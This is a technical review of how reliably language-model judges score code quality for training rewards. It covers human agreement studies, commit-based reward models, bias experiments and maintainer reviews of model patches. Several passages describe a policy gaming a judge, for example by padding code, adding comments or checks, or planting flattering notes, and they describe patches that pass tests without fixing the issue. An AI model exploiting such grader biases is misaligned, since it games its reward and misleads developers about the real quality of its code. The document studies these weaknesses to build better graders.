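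A wider spread of code quality would also raise agreement, even if the raters were no more accurate. For example, if each rater's score is the code's true quality plus an error with a standard deviation of 1 point, two raters correlate at 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2 when true quality has a standard deviation of 0.5, and at 4 / 5 = 0.8 when it has a standard deviation of 2. The Java methods came from real projects, and in CoReEval people rated only 6% of the Java code unreadable, so most of it lay in a narrow range of quality.

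*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) covers source code reconstructed from compiled files, which is notoriously ugly, and versions that a language model has tidied up. The two differ greatly, and the judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.77 with one human rater's. A wide spread in ratings makes agreement easier to detect but does not create it. People's ratings of CUDA code were also well spread, with 31% of the code rated unreadable and 16% readable, but the judges' correlation with them was zero.

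In the decompilation comparison, the judge and the person nearly always preferred the tidied version across 20 pairs of raw and tidied code, but the judge reported a gap 2.8 times as large. A correlation does not show this difference in scale. Almost all the disagreement was about how bad the raw code was, and one rater and 20 pairs are not enough to tell whose scores were closer to the truth. In group-relative training, dividing by the standard deviation would cancel a uniform exaggeration if quality were the whole reward. But if the grader adds the judge's score to a test score, an exaggerated gap gives quality more weight than the developer intended.

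Raters who work together might agree more than strangers because they share conventions about names, comments and function length. That would favour the study of review comments, whose two raters settled their differences by discussion, and it fits common experience of code review. But the CoReEval figures do not support simply ranking developers above students as a standard for judges. The zeros for Python and CUDA came from the dataset rated by 5,000 developers. Those developers came from many places and had no shared style guide, which may matter more than their experience.

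Programming language seems the weakest explanation. The Python and CUDA figures depend on one dataset, and the frontier models' figures of 0.17 to 0.19 come from Java, where CoReEval's judges had done best. Reward models for code, discussed below, also vary little across languages.

No study has changed one of these factors while holding the others fixed. An informative experiment would have the same developers and the same judges score one set of programs twice, with and without written anchors, and would include enough poor code for their scores to differ. Until then, more precise questions and a wider spread of quality look like the best explanations, with shared conventions among raters a reasonable third. A developer setting up a grader probably needs to measure agreement again for each rubric and each team.

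### Preferences taken from commits

Asking people for ratings is slow, and few ratings exist. *Back to the Future* (2026) combined all five public datasets of human-rated readability with a set labelled by its own researchers, for a total of 1,100 pieces of code. Paul and colleagues inferred preferences for their Themis reward models from what programmers did instead of using ratings. When a programmer changes a file to make it more readable and the project accepts the change, the new version is presumably better than the old one.

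For their benchmark, they searched GitHub for commits that changed a single file and used trained classifiers to find those aimed at a given quality. They kept changes that belonged to a merged pull request (a proposed change that the project accepted) and that nobody later reverted, in projects with at least 15 stars, five contributors and ten issues. Several language models then rated each change from 1 to 5 on whether it improved the quality in question and did little else. Of the benchmark's 1,499 pairs for readability and maintainability, 1,371 come from such commits, and the other 128 are fixes to maintainability problems that a static analyser had confirmed.

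The largest Themis model, with 32 billion parameters, chose the newer version in 87.6% of these pairs. The best competing model, with 70 billion parameters, did so in 75.5%, and guessing would give 50%. Even the smallest Themis model, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached 78.8%. The 32-billion model's accuracy across all criteria was between 90% and 95% in nearly every programming language tested.

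Paul and colleagues trained Themis on commits from the same pipeline, although from different projects and an earlier period. Part of its lead over general reward models therefore comes from training on the kind of change that programmers label as a clean-up. An 8-billion-parameter version trained only on readability pairs scored 71.1%, compared with 86.1% for the version trained on all five criteria. The full model, when told which criterion to apply, scored about 4 points higher than a version trained without such instructions.

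Several models that write their score as text did far worse than guessing, with accuracies of about 12% and 25%. Paul and colleagues attribute such models' poor results to the low resolution of their scores. A model that gives both versions a 4 has not picked the better one, and accuracies this far below 50% suggest that the benchmark counts ties as errors. In group-relative training, such ties would give the policy nothing to learn from.

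Commits have two advantages over ratings as evidence about a training grader. The preference comes from people who had to maintain the code, and each pair compares two versions of the same file, much as training compares several answers to the same task. But the maintainers accepted each change without saying that it made the code more readable, and they may have had other reasons. Language models decided which changes improved readability, so a high score on the benchmark partly measures agreement with other language models.

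### Where a fixed sample stops being informative

An agreement study scores a fixed sample of code, while a judge used in training scores code from a policy that changes in response to those scores.

In the rating datasets, every piece of code does something different, so a judge can agree with people just by noticing that a tangled 40-line function is harder to read than a short, simple one. In group-relative training, the judge has to rank perhaps 16 programs that all solve the same task, and after some training most of them will look alike. A correlation across unrelated snippets is weak evidence of how well a judge can rank such similar programs. The snippets are also short, averaging about 22 lines in the longer datasets, so they can't be used to test whether a judge notices duplication elsewhere in a project.

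Selecting programs by the judge's score raises developers' ratings less than it raises the judge's. Suppose the judge's scores correlate with developers' views at ρ, and the programs for a task vary roughly along a bell curve. The highest-scoring of 16 programs will be about 1.77 standard deviations above average according to the judge, but only ρ × 1.77 according to the developers, which is 1.24 if ρ is 0.7 and 0.53 if ρ is 0.3. Even a weak judge can therefore favor better code. But this calculation assumes that ρ stays the same. Once the policy starts producing code that the judge overrates, ρ falls, and the old sample contains too little of that code to reveal the drop.

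An agreement figure also doesn't distinguish random errors from consistent ones. Two judges may each have a kappa of 0.6 with the same developers. One makes unrelated mistakes, which mostly cancel out over thousands of groups. The other adds half a point whenever the code has plenty of comments, and the policy can learn to gain that half point by adding comments. In CoReEval, the judges' explanations mentioned comments most often, at 24% of all mentions, ahead of naming at 23%, while overall clarity accounted for 8%. These mentions don't prove that comments raised the scores. To test for consistent errors, researchers have to change the comments, or the order in which a judge sees two programs, without changing the quality of the code.

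## Controlled experiments on what biases a judge's score

In a controlled experiment, a judge scores two versions of the same input that differ in one feature. Any difference in score beyond the judge's normal variation between runs must come from that feature. Researchers can edit the code, for instance by renaming variables, or change only the prompt around it, for instance by swapping the order of two programs or adding a note about who wrote them.

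A change in score is an error only if the feature that changed is irrelevant to what the judge is assessing. Renaming `total_sum` to `zhVMfD` makes a program harder to read but doesn't affect whether it works, so the edit should lower a readability score and leave a correctness score unchanged.

| Change | Correctness verdict should | Readability score should |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters as variable names | stay the same | fall |
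| An extra function that nothing calls | stay the same | fall |
| A comment that misdescribes the code | stay the same | fall |
| No comments where they were helpful | stay the same | fall |
| Two programs in the opposite order | stay the same | stay the same |
| A note naming a different author | stay the same | stay the same |

Most experiments on code study judges that grade correctness, because tests supply the right answer. Their results apply directly to quality judges only in the last two rows. In the other four, they show that a feature can sway a judge, but not whether it would raise or lower a readability score.

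### Superficial edits and verdicts on correctness

*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested how six edits to a program affect language models' judgments of whether it is correct. The study used 200 beginner-level contest problems for each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect human solution per problem, and removed all existing comments from the solutions. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged every program with and without each edit. The figures below are for Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python, which the study examined most closely.

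| Version of the code | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 79.7% | 36.5% |
| Comment saying "correct code" | 88.1% | 48.2% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 81.3% | 39.8% |
| Comment implying a beginner | 76.0% | 32.2% |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 68.8% | 23.5% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 84.3% | 48.2% |
| One unused function | 81.6% | 43.2% |
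| Eight unused functions | 89.3% | 53.4% |

Each edit moved both columns in the same direction, so it mainly made the judge more lenient or stricter. Some edits also made the judge worse at telling correct code from incorrect code. The gap between the columns fell from 43 points for unedited code to 36 with random names or eight unused functions.

With 200 programs in each group, a change of two or three points could be due to chance, but the larger effects recurred across models. Misleading comments changed accuracy by 15.3 points on average. They reduced the share of correct Java programs that GPT-4o accepted from 86.5% to 59.8%. The words "correct code" raised the share of correct Python programs that Llama 3.1 70B accepted from 49% to 83%, and the share of wrong ones from 17% to 42%. Larger models were not reliably more robust, and misleading comments affected GPT-4o more than GPT-4o-mini.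 All six judges are now old, and the study doesn't show how much a current model would improve on them.

Moon and colleagues also tried to reduce these biases by having the judge write test cases before giving its verdict. This greatly reduced the effect of misleading comments but reduced the effect of random names much less, and accuracy on unedited code fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. A correctness gate is a better option because it runs real tests, so the grader doesn't need the judge's opinion on whether the code works.

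Removing the comments before the judge sees the code would eliminate four of the six problems. In *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), removing comments lowered the average accuracy of 12 correctness judges only from 70.3% to 69.3%, and a few judges improved slightly. A readability judge needs to see the comments, however, so a grader could remove them only for criteria that comments shouldn't affect.

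### Readability scores after changes to comments and names

In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation*, Simões and Venson (2025) had nine models score 12 Java classes for readability from 0 to 100, ten times each. They repeated the scoring after each of three changes to the classes: removing the comments, replacing the names of variables and methods with names of vegetables and herbs, and fixing faults that a static analyser had found.

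Removing the comments had little effect. Of the 108 average scores (nine models times 12 classes), about 40 fell, nine rose and the rest stayed the same. Seven of the nine models gave the class `Month` the same average score without its comments, which had made up 63% of its lines. CoReEval's judges had mentioned comments more often than anything else in their explanations, so a judge's explanation seems a poor guide to what determines its score.

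The vegetable names lowered almost every score, but by very different amounts. For a class that computes summary statistics, the score fell by 8% with Llama 3.1 8B, 28% with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The score from an older static model of readability fell by less than 1% for the same class, and the static analyser reported no change. This is good evidence that language models detect whether a name fits what it refers to, which is important and which fixed rules miss. But calling a variable `potato` is an extreme edit, and it doesn't show whether a judge can tell an adequate name from a good one. No people scored the edited classes either, so there is no way to tell whether 8% or 78% is closer to the right reduction.

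Bad names made Moon and colleagues' judges more likely to call a program correct, while they made Simões and Venson's judges call programs less readable. The two studies used different models and different names, so the comparison is rough, but it illustrates why a bias in correctness verdicts does not necessarily carry over to quality scores.

Simões and Venson also measured variation between runs. At least one of the ten scores differed from the rest in 9% to 15% of cases, depending on the version of the code, and the standard deviation in those cases was usually between 1 and 6 points. Some of this stability probably comes from the judges using only a few round numbers. Many of the reductions are exactly 11.8%, which matches a fall from 85 to 75. Using so few numbers makes scores more repeatable, but it also gives programs of somewhat different quality the same score.

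Pairwise verdicts can be less stable. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, choose between each pair of answers twice. It made the same choice both times in 91% of comparisons between bug fixes, 84% between programs and 71% between unit tests. Averaging four calls halves the standard deviation of this random variation but does not remove any consistent bias.

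### The order of two programs

When a judge compares two programs, the order in which it sees them can change its verdict, a bias that scoring programs one at a time avoids. Jiang and colleagues assembled 5,352 pairs of answers to contest problems, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and had 26 judges compare every pair in both orders. Accuracy differed between the two orders by as much as 14 percentage points. For a judge with a gap that large, the order alone must have decided the verdict on at least 14% of the pairs.

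The effect of answer order varied by judge, so no fixed correction would work for all of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to favour the second answer. Qwen3-32B did better with the correct answer first when comparing new programs, but with the correct answer second when comparing repairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was affected least.

Order probably matters more when two answers are hard to tell apart. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, another of Zhao and colleagues' judges, was right more often when the correct program came first, by 12 points on easy problems and 20 on hard ones. A policy's programs for one task may differ in quality much less than a correct program differs from a wrong one, so order could affect a quality judge more than these figures suggest.

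The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders, count a win only if the same program wins both times, and otherwise call the pair a tie. This doubles the number of judgments. Picking the order at random for each pair requires only one judgment and turns the bias into noise that mostly averages out over many groups.

Scoring each program separately removes the problem but creates ties. When Jiang and colleagues had ten judges rate single programs from 1 to 5, the correct and the incorrect program got the same rating in 37% to 60% of pairs. QwQ-32B, one of the better judges, tied on 47% of pairs. When its ratings differed, the correct program got the higher rating 86% of the time.

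### Notes about unchanged code

Zhao and colleagues used the same pairs to test how a judge responds when the prompt describes the two answers. They left both programs unchanged and added a short note, such as one saying that the first came from a well-known model and the second from an anonymous system. They ran each comparison with the correct program first and then second, which let them separate the note's influence from any real improvement in judgment.

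The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first program in code-generation pairs, averaged over both orders. An unbiased judge would choose it 50% of the time.

| Note about the first program | First program chosen |
|---|---|
| No note | 58% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 92% |
| Follows a standard expert handbook | 77% |
| Written by a well-known model | 64% |
| Written by the judge's own model family | 59% |
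| Preferred by 90% of developers | 56% |
| Extended and highly detailed | 29% |

With the note about a confident tone, the judge chose the first program about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so it was barely using the code. The judge was a weak 3-billion-parameter model, and a strong one would probably resist the note better. The study's GPT results cannot count as independent evidence, because all 33 of the overall changes it reports for GPT, across 11 notes and three tasks, equal the changes for Qwen3-4B to the hundredth of a point. Separate measurements would almost never agree so exactly, which is a reason to treat the rest of the study with some caution.

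Graders don't normally add such notes, but a policy can make similar claims in a comment or in the message that accompanies its code. Raghavendra and colleagues withheld the policy's reasoning and gave the judge only the code and the task. This removes the message but leaves the comments in the code.

### Whether judges overrate long code

The most direct evidence of verbosity bias in code comes from Moon and colleagues, who added unused functions to Python programs. Adding eight made the programs more than five times as long and raised the share of wrong programs that Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted from 36.5% to 53.4%. Adding one had no consistent effect across models. The researchers point out that unused functions add needless complexity as well as length, so the experiment can't separate the two. Longer variable names also made Gemini more lenient. Compared with the original names, random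 one-letter names made it slightly stricter, but two-letter names made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length up to 48 letters.

The label had the opposite effect in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, where the judge chose a program half as often when a note called it extended and highly detailed. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a judge may well penalize verbosity that is pointed out and still reward unlabelled padding.

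Kadam cites a study in which judges preferred longer explanations of code, while the developers they stand in for preferred shorter ones. This finding is about explanations and may not apply to the code itself. A developer who wants a short explanation may still want a program with full error handling.

There is moderate evidence that extra length makes correctness judges more lenient, and weaker evidence that it does the same to quality judges. None of these experiments padded a function and asked a judge to rate its readability. That test would be easy to run, because the padded version of a function like the one that averages exam marks should clearly score lower.

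Length control is the standard remedy. One form estimates how much the judge's score rises with length and subtracts that amount. Suppose that, over many programs for the same tasks, the score rises by 0.02 for every ten extra lines. A 40-line program that scores 0.80 and a 20-line program that scores 0.76 then tie after the correction, because the difference in length accounts for the full 0.04 gap. Another form has the writers keep their programs to a similar length.

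Both forms suit prose better than code. Needless length is a fault that a code-quality rubric is meant to catch, and a correction that removes every effect of length also removes part of the penalty for that fault. Extra length may also be useful, for example if the longer program handles an empty file and the shorter one crashes. Kadam cites a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-written functions in which complexity measures carried little information once the analysis controlled for size, so a full correction could leave little to reward.

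A rubric for code is probably better if it names the defect. Criteria such as "every function is called somewhere" and "no branch could be deleted without changing the result" specify what kind of length is bad, and a static analyser can check the first without a judge. None of the experiments here compares a judge's verbosity bias with and without such criteria. Naming more general topics didn't help CoReEval's judges, but criteria that a judge can verify in the code may do better.

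### Familiar idioms and project conventions

A different worry is that a judge favours whichever way of writing something is most common in its training data. These two functions both return the first free seat, or `None` if there isn't one:

```python
def first_free_seat(seats):
    for seat in seats:
        if seat.is_free:
            return seat
    return None
```

```python
def first_free_seat(seats):
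    return next((seat for seat in seats if seat.is_free), None)
```

Both forms are sound. A beginner will probably find the first easier, while a team that uses the second throughout its code may prefer it. Readability therefore depends partly on familiarity, and a judge may be right to mark down an unusual idiom. The judge is wrong if the people who maintain the code know the idiom well and it scores the code by the habits of programmers in general instead of theirs.

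The evidence for this bias is weak and indirect. Jiang and colleagues found that judges' accuracy depended on which model had written the programs, even after they adjusted for some programs being harder to judge. QwQ-32B, for example, judged programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet much more accurately than programs by two Gemini models. Jiang and colleagues suggest that coding style or formatting may influence the verdicts, which is plausible, but their experiment didn't vary either one while holding the rest of the program fixed.

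None of these studies tests whether judges mark down unusual but sound idioms, or conventions that only one project uses. Moon and colleagues deliberately left out conventions specific to one language. Zhao and colleagues list a preference for a coding style among the biases they meant to test, but the note in their published prompt assigns the first program to "minority groups" and doesn't mention style.

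A project convention would make a cleaner test, because it separates what is familiar to the team from what is familiar to the model. Suppose a project always returns its own constant, `NO_SEAT`, instead of `None` when a seat is missing. Researchers could have a judge score a version of the function that returns `None` and one that returns `NO_SEAT`, first with a general rubric and then with one that includes the project's rule. A preference for `None` under the general rubric would show only that the judge lacked information, but if the preference persisted under the second rubric, it would be bias. Writing the convention into the rubric would supply the missing information, and an agent that reads the repository before grading could find at least some of the conventions itself.

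### Whether judges prefer their own model's code

Self-preference means that a judge gives code from its own model, or a closely related one, a higher score than the code deserves. Kadam notes that general-purpose judges show it, along with position and verbosity biases. For code, the only direct evidence here is one weak test. Zhao and colleagues told Qwen2.5-Coder-3B that the first program came from its own model family, and its choices hardly changed (58% without the note, 59% with it). But the label was false, so the test couldn't show whether a model might respond to features of its own writing without recognising them as its own.

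CodeJudgeBench doesn't test whether judges favor their own code either, because both answers in each pair come from the same model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 73% of its own pairs and 90% of the pairs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but nearly every judge was less accurate on Gemini's pairs, probably because Gemini's mistakes were subtler.

A proper test for self-preference needs at least two models that each judge both models' code. Suppose model A gives its own programs an average of 8 and model B's programs 7, while model B gives both sets 7.5. A's programs lead by 1 point when A judges and are tied with B's when B judges. If A's code were better, it would lead under both judges, and if A were a lenient judge, it would give both sets higher scores. Neither explains why the lead depends on the judge, so the likely reason is self-preference by at least one of the models.

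A fixed bonus for programs from the judge's own model family would cancel out in group-relative training, as any constant leniency does. But if the judge gave larger bonuses to programs that more closely resembled what it would have written, the policy would drift towards the judge's style, even if the two models were unrelated.

Using judges from several vendors should dilute any one model's preference for its own work, but it doesn't help with preferences that all the judges share, and their agreement can then be mistaken for confirmation. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* describes a case from document analysis, in which a pipeline guided a model through set steps, such as looking for hidden assumptions and for what was missing. Judges from three vendors all rated its output higher than that of a single prompt, by 8% to 32% depending on the judge and the field. Four domain experts, who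 didn't know which output was which, were divided.

### Polished prose and expert-aligned rubrics

Meta's researchers have studied a shared preference of this kind in prose, controlling for order and length. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) remedy it by training a writer with rubrics that they first align with human experts. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a news report on Meta's earlier blog post, gives the figures.

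The researchers took published computer science papers, removed one section, such as the introduction or the conclusion, and had a model write a replacement whose length was within roughly 15% of the original's. A judge then compared the two sections in both orders. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 each served as writer and as judge. The judge preferred the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the combination of writer and judge.

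Rubrics made this worse. When GPT-5.6 wrote grading criteria for each section, the model's version scored higher every time. According to Meta, the first rubrics tended to penalise experts for things they had left out on purpose and to reward the model for breadth and fluency. A code rubric could easily do the same. If it rewards documentation, input validation and error handling, a program that includes them everywhere will score higher than one whose author left out checks because the input was already known to be valid.

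Meta's fix is to revise the instructions for writing rubrics. The researchers collect passages by experts, have a model write alternatives, and revise the instructions until the resulting rubrics score the experts' passages higher than the model's. They then train the writer against these rubrics, look for weaknesses in its output, and repeat the process. In a preliminary check with 52 sections from 13 papers, the experts' passages in the validation papers initially scored an average of 4.2 points below the model's. After seven rounds of revision they scored 2.76 points above, having first moved ahead in the fourth round.

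The human evidence consists of only 38 blind comparisons between the trained writer, a version of Qwen3.5-27B, and the same model before training. The researchers made 18 of them, on sections of their own papers, and preferred the trained model 16 times. Readers of stories made the other 20 and preferred it 19 times. These large margins show that the trained model writes better than the untrained one, but they don't show that readers prefer the experts' originals to the models' replacements, which the method assumes. The results also varied by type of text. On Wikipedia articles, training raised the model's rubric score only from 2.7 to 4.0, on a scale where human writing counts as 10.

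Rubrics revised until human writing wins could also come to reward signs of human authorship instead of quality. For code, the commits that Paul and colleagues collected offer a way to avoid this problem. They contain a file before and after a programmer improved it, and in many cases people presumably wrote both versions. In those cases, human authorship alone can't explain why a rubric reliably scores the later version higher.

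## Evidence from code review and deployed graders

Controlled experiments show which features can sway a judge, but a developer building a training grader also needs to know whether its verdicts match the decisions of people who maintain the code. Maintainers make these decisions in code review, where they read a proposed change and either merge it into the project or ask for corrections. Merging has consequences that a rating on a five-point scale does not, because maintainers will later have to fix and extend the merged code. The decision also depends on both function and quality, since maintainers reject code that doesn't work or is badly written.

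### Maintainers' verdicts on patches that passed the tests

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of such decisions. It used issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects, which counts a patch as correct if it passes the project's tests. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the issues. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the figures describe models that are now several generations old.

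The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood when each issue was open. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They accepted it or requested changes, and gave a main reason for each rejection. Unlike in a normal review, METR removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the models. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that usually run on a pull request, although they knew the patches had passed a set of tests.

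The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. On average they rated these patches 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over small points on which maintainers differ. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

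After this adjustment, the merge rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. Without it, the difference was 35 points. These two figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the issues and would have had a patch merged on about 23%. The maintainers therefore accepted roughly 40% of the model patches that passed, compared with nearly 70% of the human-written patches.

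With only 47 human patches, the 68% is uncertain by about 13 points either way, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap would shrink to about 16 points if the true figure were 55% and grow to about 30 if it were 81%, so the gap is real in either case. Its size in other projects is much harder to estimate. Among these three, the adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One maintainer reviewed all the pytest patches, so the study can't show whether the project is strict or only that maintainer is.

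The maintainers rejected patches for poor code quality, for breaking other code, and for failing to fix the issue, in proportions that varied by model. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers rejected many of the additional passing patches only for their quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mostly in quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. Because each rejection counts under one main reason, the quality category probably leaves out patches that were both broken and badly written.

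Some of the rejected patches worked but ignored the project's standards, and a judge is meant to catch these. Others passed the tests without fixing the issue, so a correctness gate would have let them through, and the policy would have received a quality reward for tidy code that doesn't work. METR's study shows how much the tests miss, but METR did not run a judge on any of the patches, so the study doesn't show how much a judge would catch.

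The models also had only one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR thinks it likely that better prompts and feedback could resolve many of the quality problems. Agents' pull requests fare better in everyday use. Kadam cites a sample of 567 from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and projects merged 83.8% of them. For most of these, a person had presumably chosen the task and reviewed the result before submitting it, and may have corrected it. METR's figure is more representative of what a training grader scores, because the grader has to score every attempt and not just those somebody thought worth submitting. Merged code can also have quality problems. In a study of merged bug fixes by agents, also cited by Kadam, a static analyser still found many minor design faults.

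### Precision and false positives

A grader that accepts or rejects patches makes a false positive when it accepts a patch the maintainers would reject, and a false negative when it rejects a patch they would merge. The false-positive rate is the share of bad patches that the grader accepts. Precision is the share of accepted patches that are good.

By this measure, the SWE-bench tests had a precision of about 40% as a predictor of merging. False negatives seem much rarer. In a small check by METR, maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue.

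A grader's precision depends partly on how much of the code it grades is good. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good patches and 20% of bad ones. If 60 out of 100 patches are good, it accepts 54 good and 8 bad, a precision of 87%. If only 20 are good, it accepts 18 good and 16 bad, and its precision falls to 53%. Precision measured on code from a company's own engineers therefore doesn't apply to a policy early in training, which writes far more bad code.

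Meta's Code Quality Score, which the company described in August 2025, is a deployed system that comments on code. Frontier models of the time, working alone, had a precision below 33%, meaning that less than a third of the problems they reported were real. Meta instead fine-tuned two Llama 3 models, one to find quality problems in a change and one to critique the resulting comments, and used a language-model judge in preparing the data for preference training. A filter then removes weak comments before a developer sees them. Developers' feedback consistently put the helpfulness of the remaining comments at about 60% from week to week.

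That is a respectable figure for a tool people use at work, although Meta measured it on its own code and staff. It covers only the comments that passed the filter, so it doesn't measure how many real problems the system missed. Missed problems matter more in training than in review. If a review tool withholds an uncertain comment, the developer is no worse off than without the tool. But a grader that deducts points for each reported problem gives full marks when it reports none, so a filter that makes the comments more precise also makes the grader more lenient.

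False alarms also do different damage in code review and in training. Developers who get two bad comments for every good one will soon stop reading them, whatever the comments are about. Training keeps using the judge's scores even when many are wrong, so the false alarms that matter there are the consistent ones. If the judge always marks code down for omitting the same unnecessary check, the policy will learn to add that check everywhere.

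Replacing the judge with a static analyser doesn't remove the problem. Kadam cites a user study of CORE, a tool that uses language models to fix the faults that analysers report. Reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that passed the checks of the analyser CodeQL.

### FrontierCode's rubrics

FrontierCode, the benchmark in which maintainers set the standard for their own projects, comes closer to a complete quality grader. Cognition launched it in June 2026 with 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers built the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. The instructions are deliberately short, about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. An agent gets the project's general guidelines on tests and style and must work out the rest from the code.

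The grader uses programs wherever a program can settle the matter and a judge for what remains:

| What it checks | How it checks |
|---|---|
| The patch solves the problem | Runs the maintainer's tests |
| The patch breaks nothing and follows formatting rules | Runs the project's own commands |
| The agent's new tests are meaningful | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
| The patch changes only what it needs to | Limits the files and lines it may touch, sometimes with help from a language model |
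| The code is readable and follows the project's conventions | A judge scores the change against a written criterion, and the score must reach a threshold |

Fixed tests can reject a good solution because it names a function or words an error message differently. For complex tasks, a language model therefore adapts the tests to the agent's code before they run. This should reduce false negatives, but it also lets a language model influence the correctness verdict, which a plain correctness gate avoids.

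Each criterion is either a blocker, meaning a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that fails it, or a weighted non-blocker. A patch that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the whole rubric that it satisfies. This extends the correctness gate, because a blocker can concern design as well as function.

One of Cognition's examples comes from a C++ project. The task was to write a helper, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings to the standard error stream, and to use it everywhere the program prints a warning. For a warning of several lines, the maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the helper, along these lines:

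```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is unsafe.\n"
              << "Use it only for testing.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the helper:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is unsafe.\n";
std::cerr << "Use it only for testing.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text today, so no test of the output can distinguish them. If the project later writes warnings to a file, the first version will need no change, but the second will send half of each message to the wrong place. This is a maintainability fault, and the criterion is a blocker, so the patch scored 0.

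The procedure for checking the rubrics is more thorough than any other in the published work on code graders. Each rubric's author explains every criterion, then tries to beat the rubric with a lazy or deliberately wrong solution. Cognition's agent, Devin, looks for further loopholes. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, to check whether the rubric is too rigid. Finally, they write four solutions meant to earn different scores between 0 and 100%, and an experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review the result.

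The four graded solutions are the part most relevant to training. Cognition reasons that two working solutions can differ on every quality criterion, so the only useful check is whether the scores rank several solutions to one task correctly. Group-relative training also depends on the grader ranking solutions correctly, although a policy's attempts usually differ less than solutions an author wrote to earn different scores.

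### The 81% claim and the maintainers' standard

Cognition says that FrontierCode is much more accurate than earlier benchmarks, but its launch post makes two different claims. It says in one place that FrontierCode's false-positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, and in another that FrontierCode produces 81% fewer false positives and false negatives combined than other leading benchmarks. The post describes the method only as an analysis of agent trajectories and does not explain who decided which solutions were really wrong.

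An 81% reduction would take an error rate of 30% to about 6%, or one of 5% to about 1%. SWE-Bench Pro's starting rate was probably high. Kadam cites a check in which an independent judge disputed the verdicts of SWE-Bench Pro's tests in 32.4% of runs, but only 1.4% for DeepSWE, a benchmark with handwritten tests and no quality rubric. Careful tests alone can evidently remove most of the errors, so the 81% is weak evidence for FrontierCode's judge. Cognition also defines a false positive as an incorrect solution that passes, which excludes ugly code that works.

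A comparison with maintainers' decisions would be more important, but Cognition's launch post doesn't report one in which maintainers reviewed models' patches without seeing the scores. Maintainers wrote the rubrics, which is good evidence that the criteria cover the right things, but each rubric records what its author expected to care about before seeing most of the patches. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the changes that their own projects had merged, so a second maintainer might well choose different blockers. People willing to spend 40 hours on a single task may also be stricter than the average reviewer.

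According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the benchmark's reference solution differs from the project's own merged change in 80% of tasks, up from 60% in the first version. Closer audits had often found faults in the merged changes, including a security hole that Cognition reported to the project. A developer may want a training reward to be stricter than everyday practice, but "mergeable" then means that a patch satisfies an improved rubric, not that the project would probably merge it.

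### Current scores and who measures them

FrontierCode 2.0, from 27 October 2026, draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blocking criteria. Its reference solutions change 67% more files than those of version 1.1. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. If the instructions mention a bug in one function and a sister function has the same bug, for example, the agent should fix both. Cognition gives these scores, each at the model's best setting for reasoning effort:

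| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Cognition runs the benchmark and also competes on it with its own model, SWE-2. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) opens with the model's 50.0% score on version 1.1, within a point of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at a 64% lower cost. The tasks are private, which keeps them out of training data but also prevents outsiders from inspecting the rubrics. The *FrontierCode 1.1* page from Epoch AI, an independent research group that tracks AI progress, isn't a separate check on the results because it takes them from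 Cognition's leaderboard.

The scores don't suggest that Cognition has tilted the benchmark in its own favor. Its model, SWE-2, dropped from third place to sixth of the eight models on version 2.0. Cognition trained SWE-2 from Kimi K3, and SWE-2 led K3 by 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one. If the training had mainly fitted SWE-2 to the old benchmark, that lead should have shrunk.

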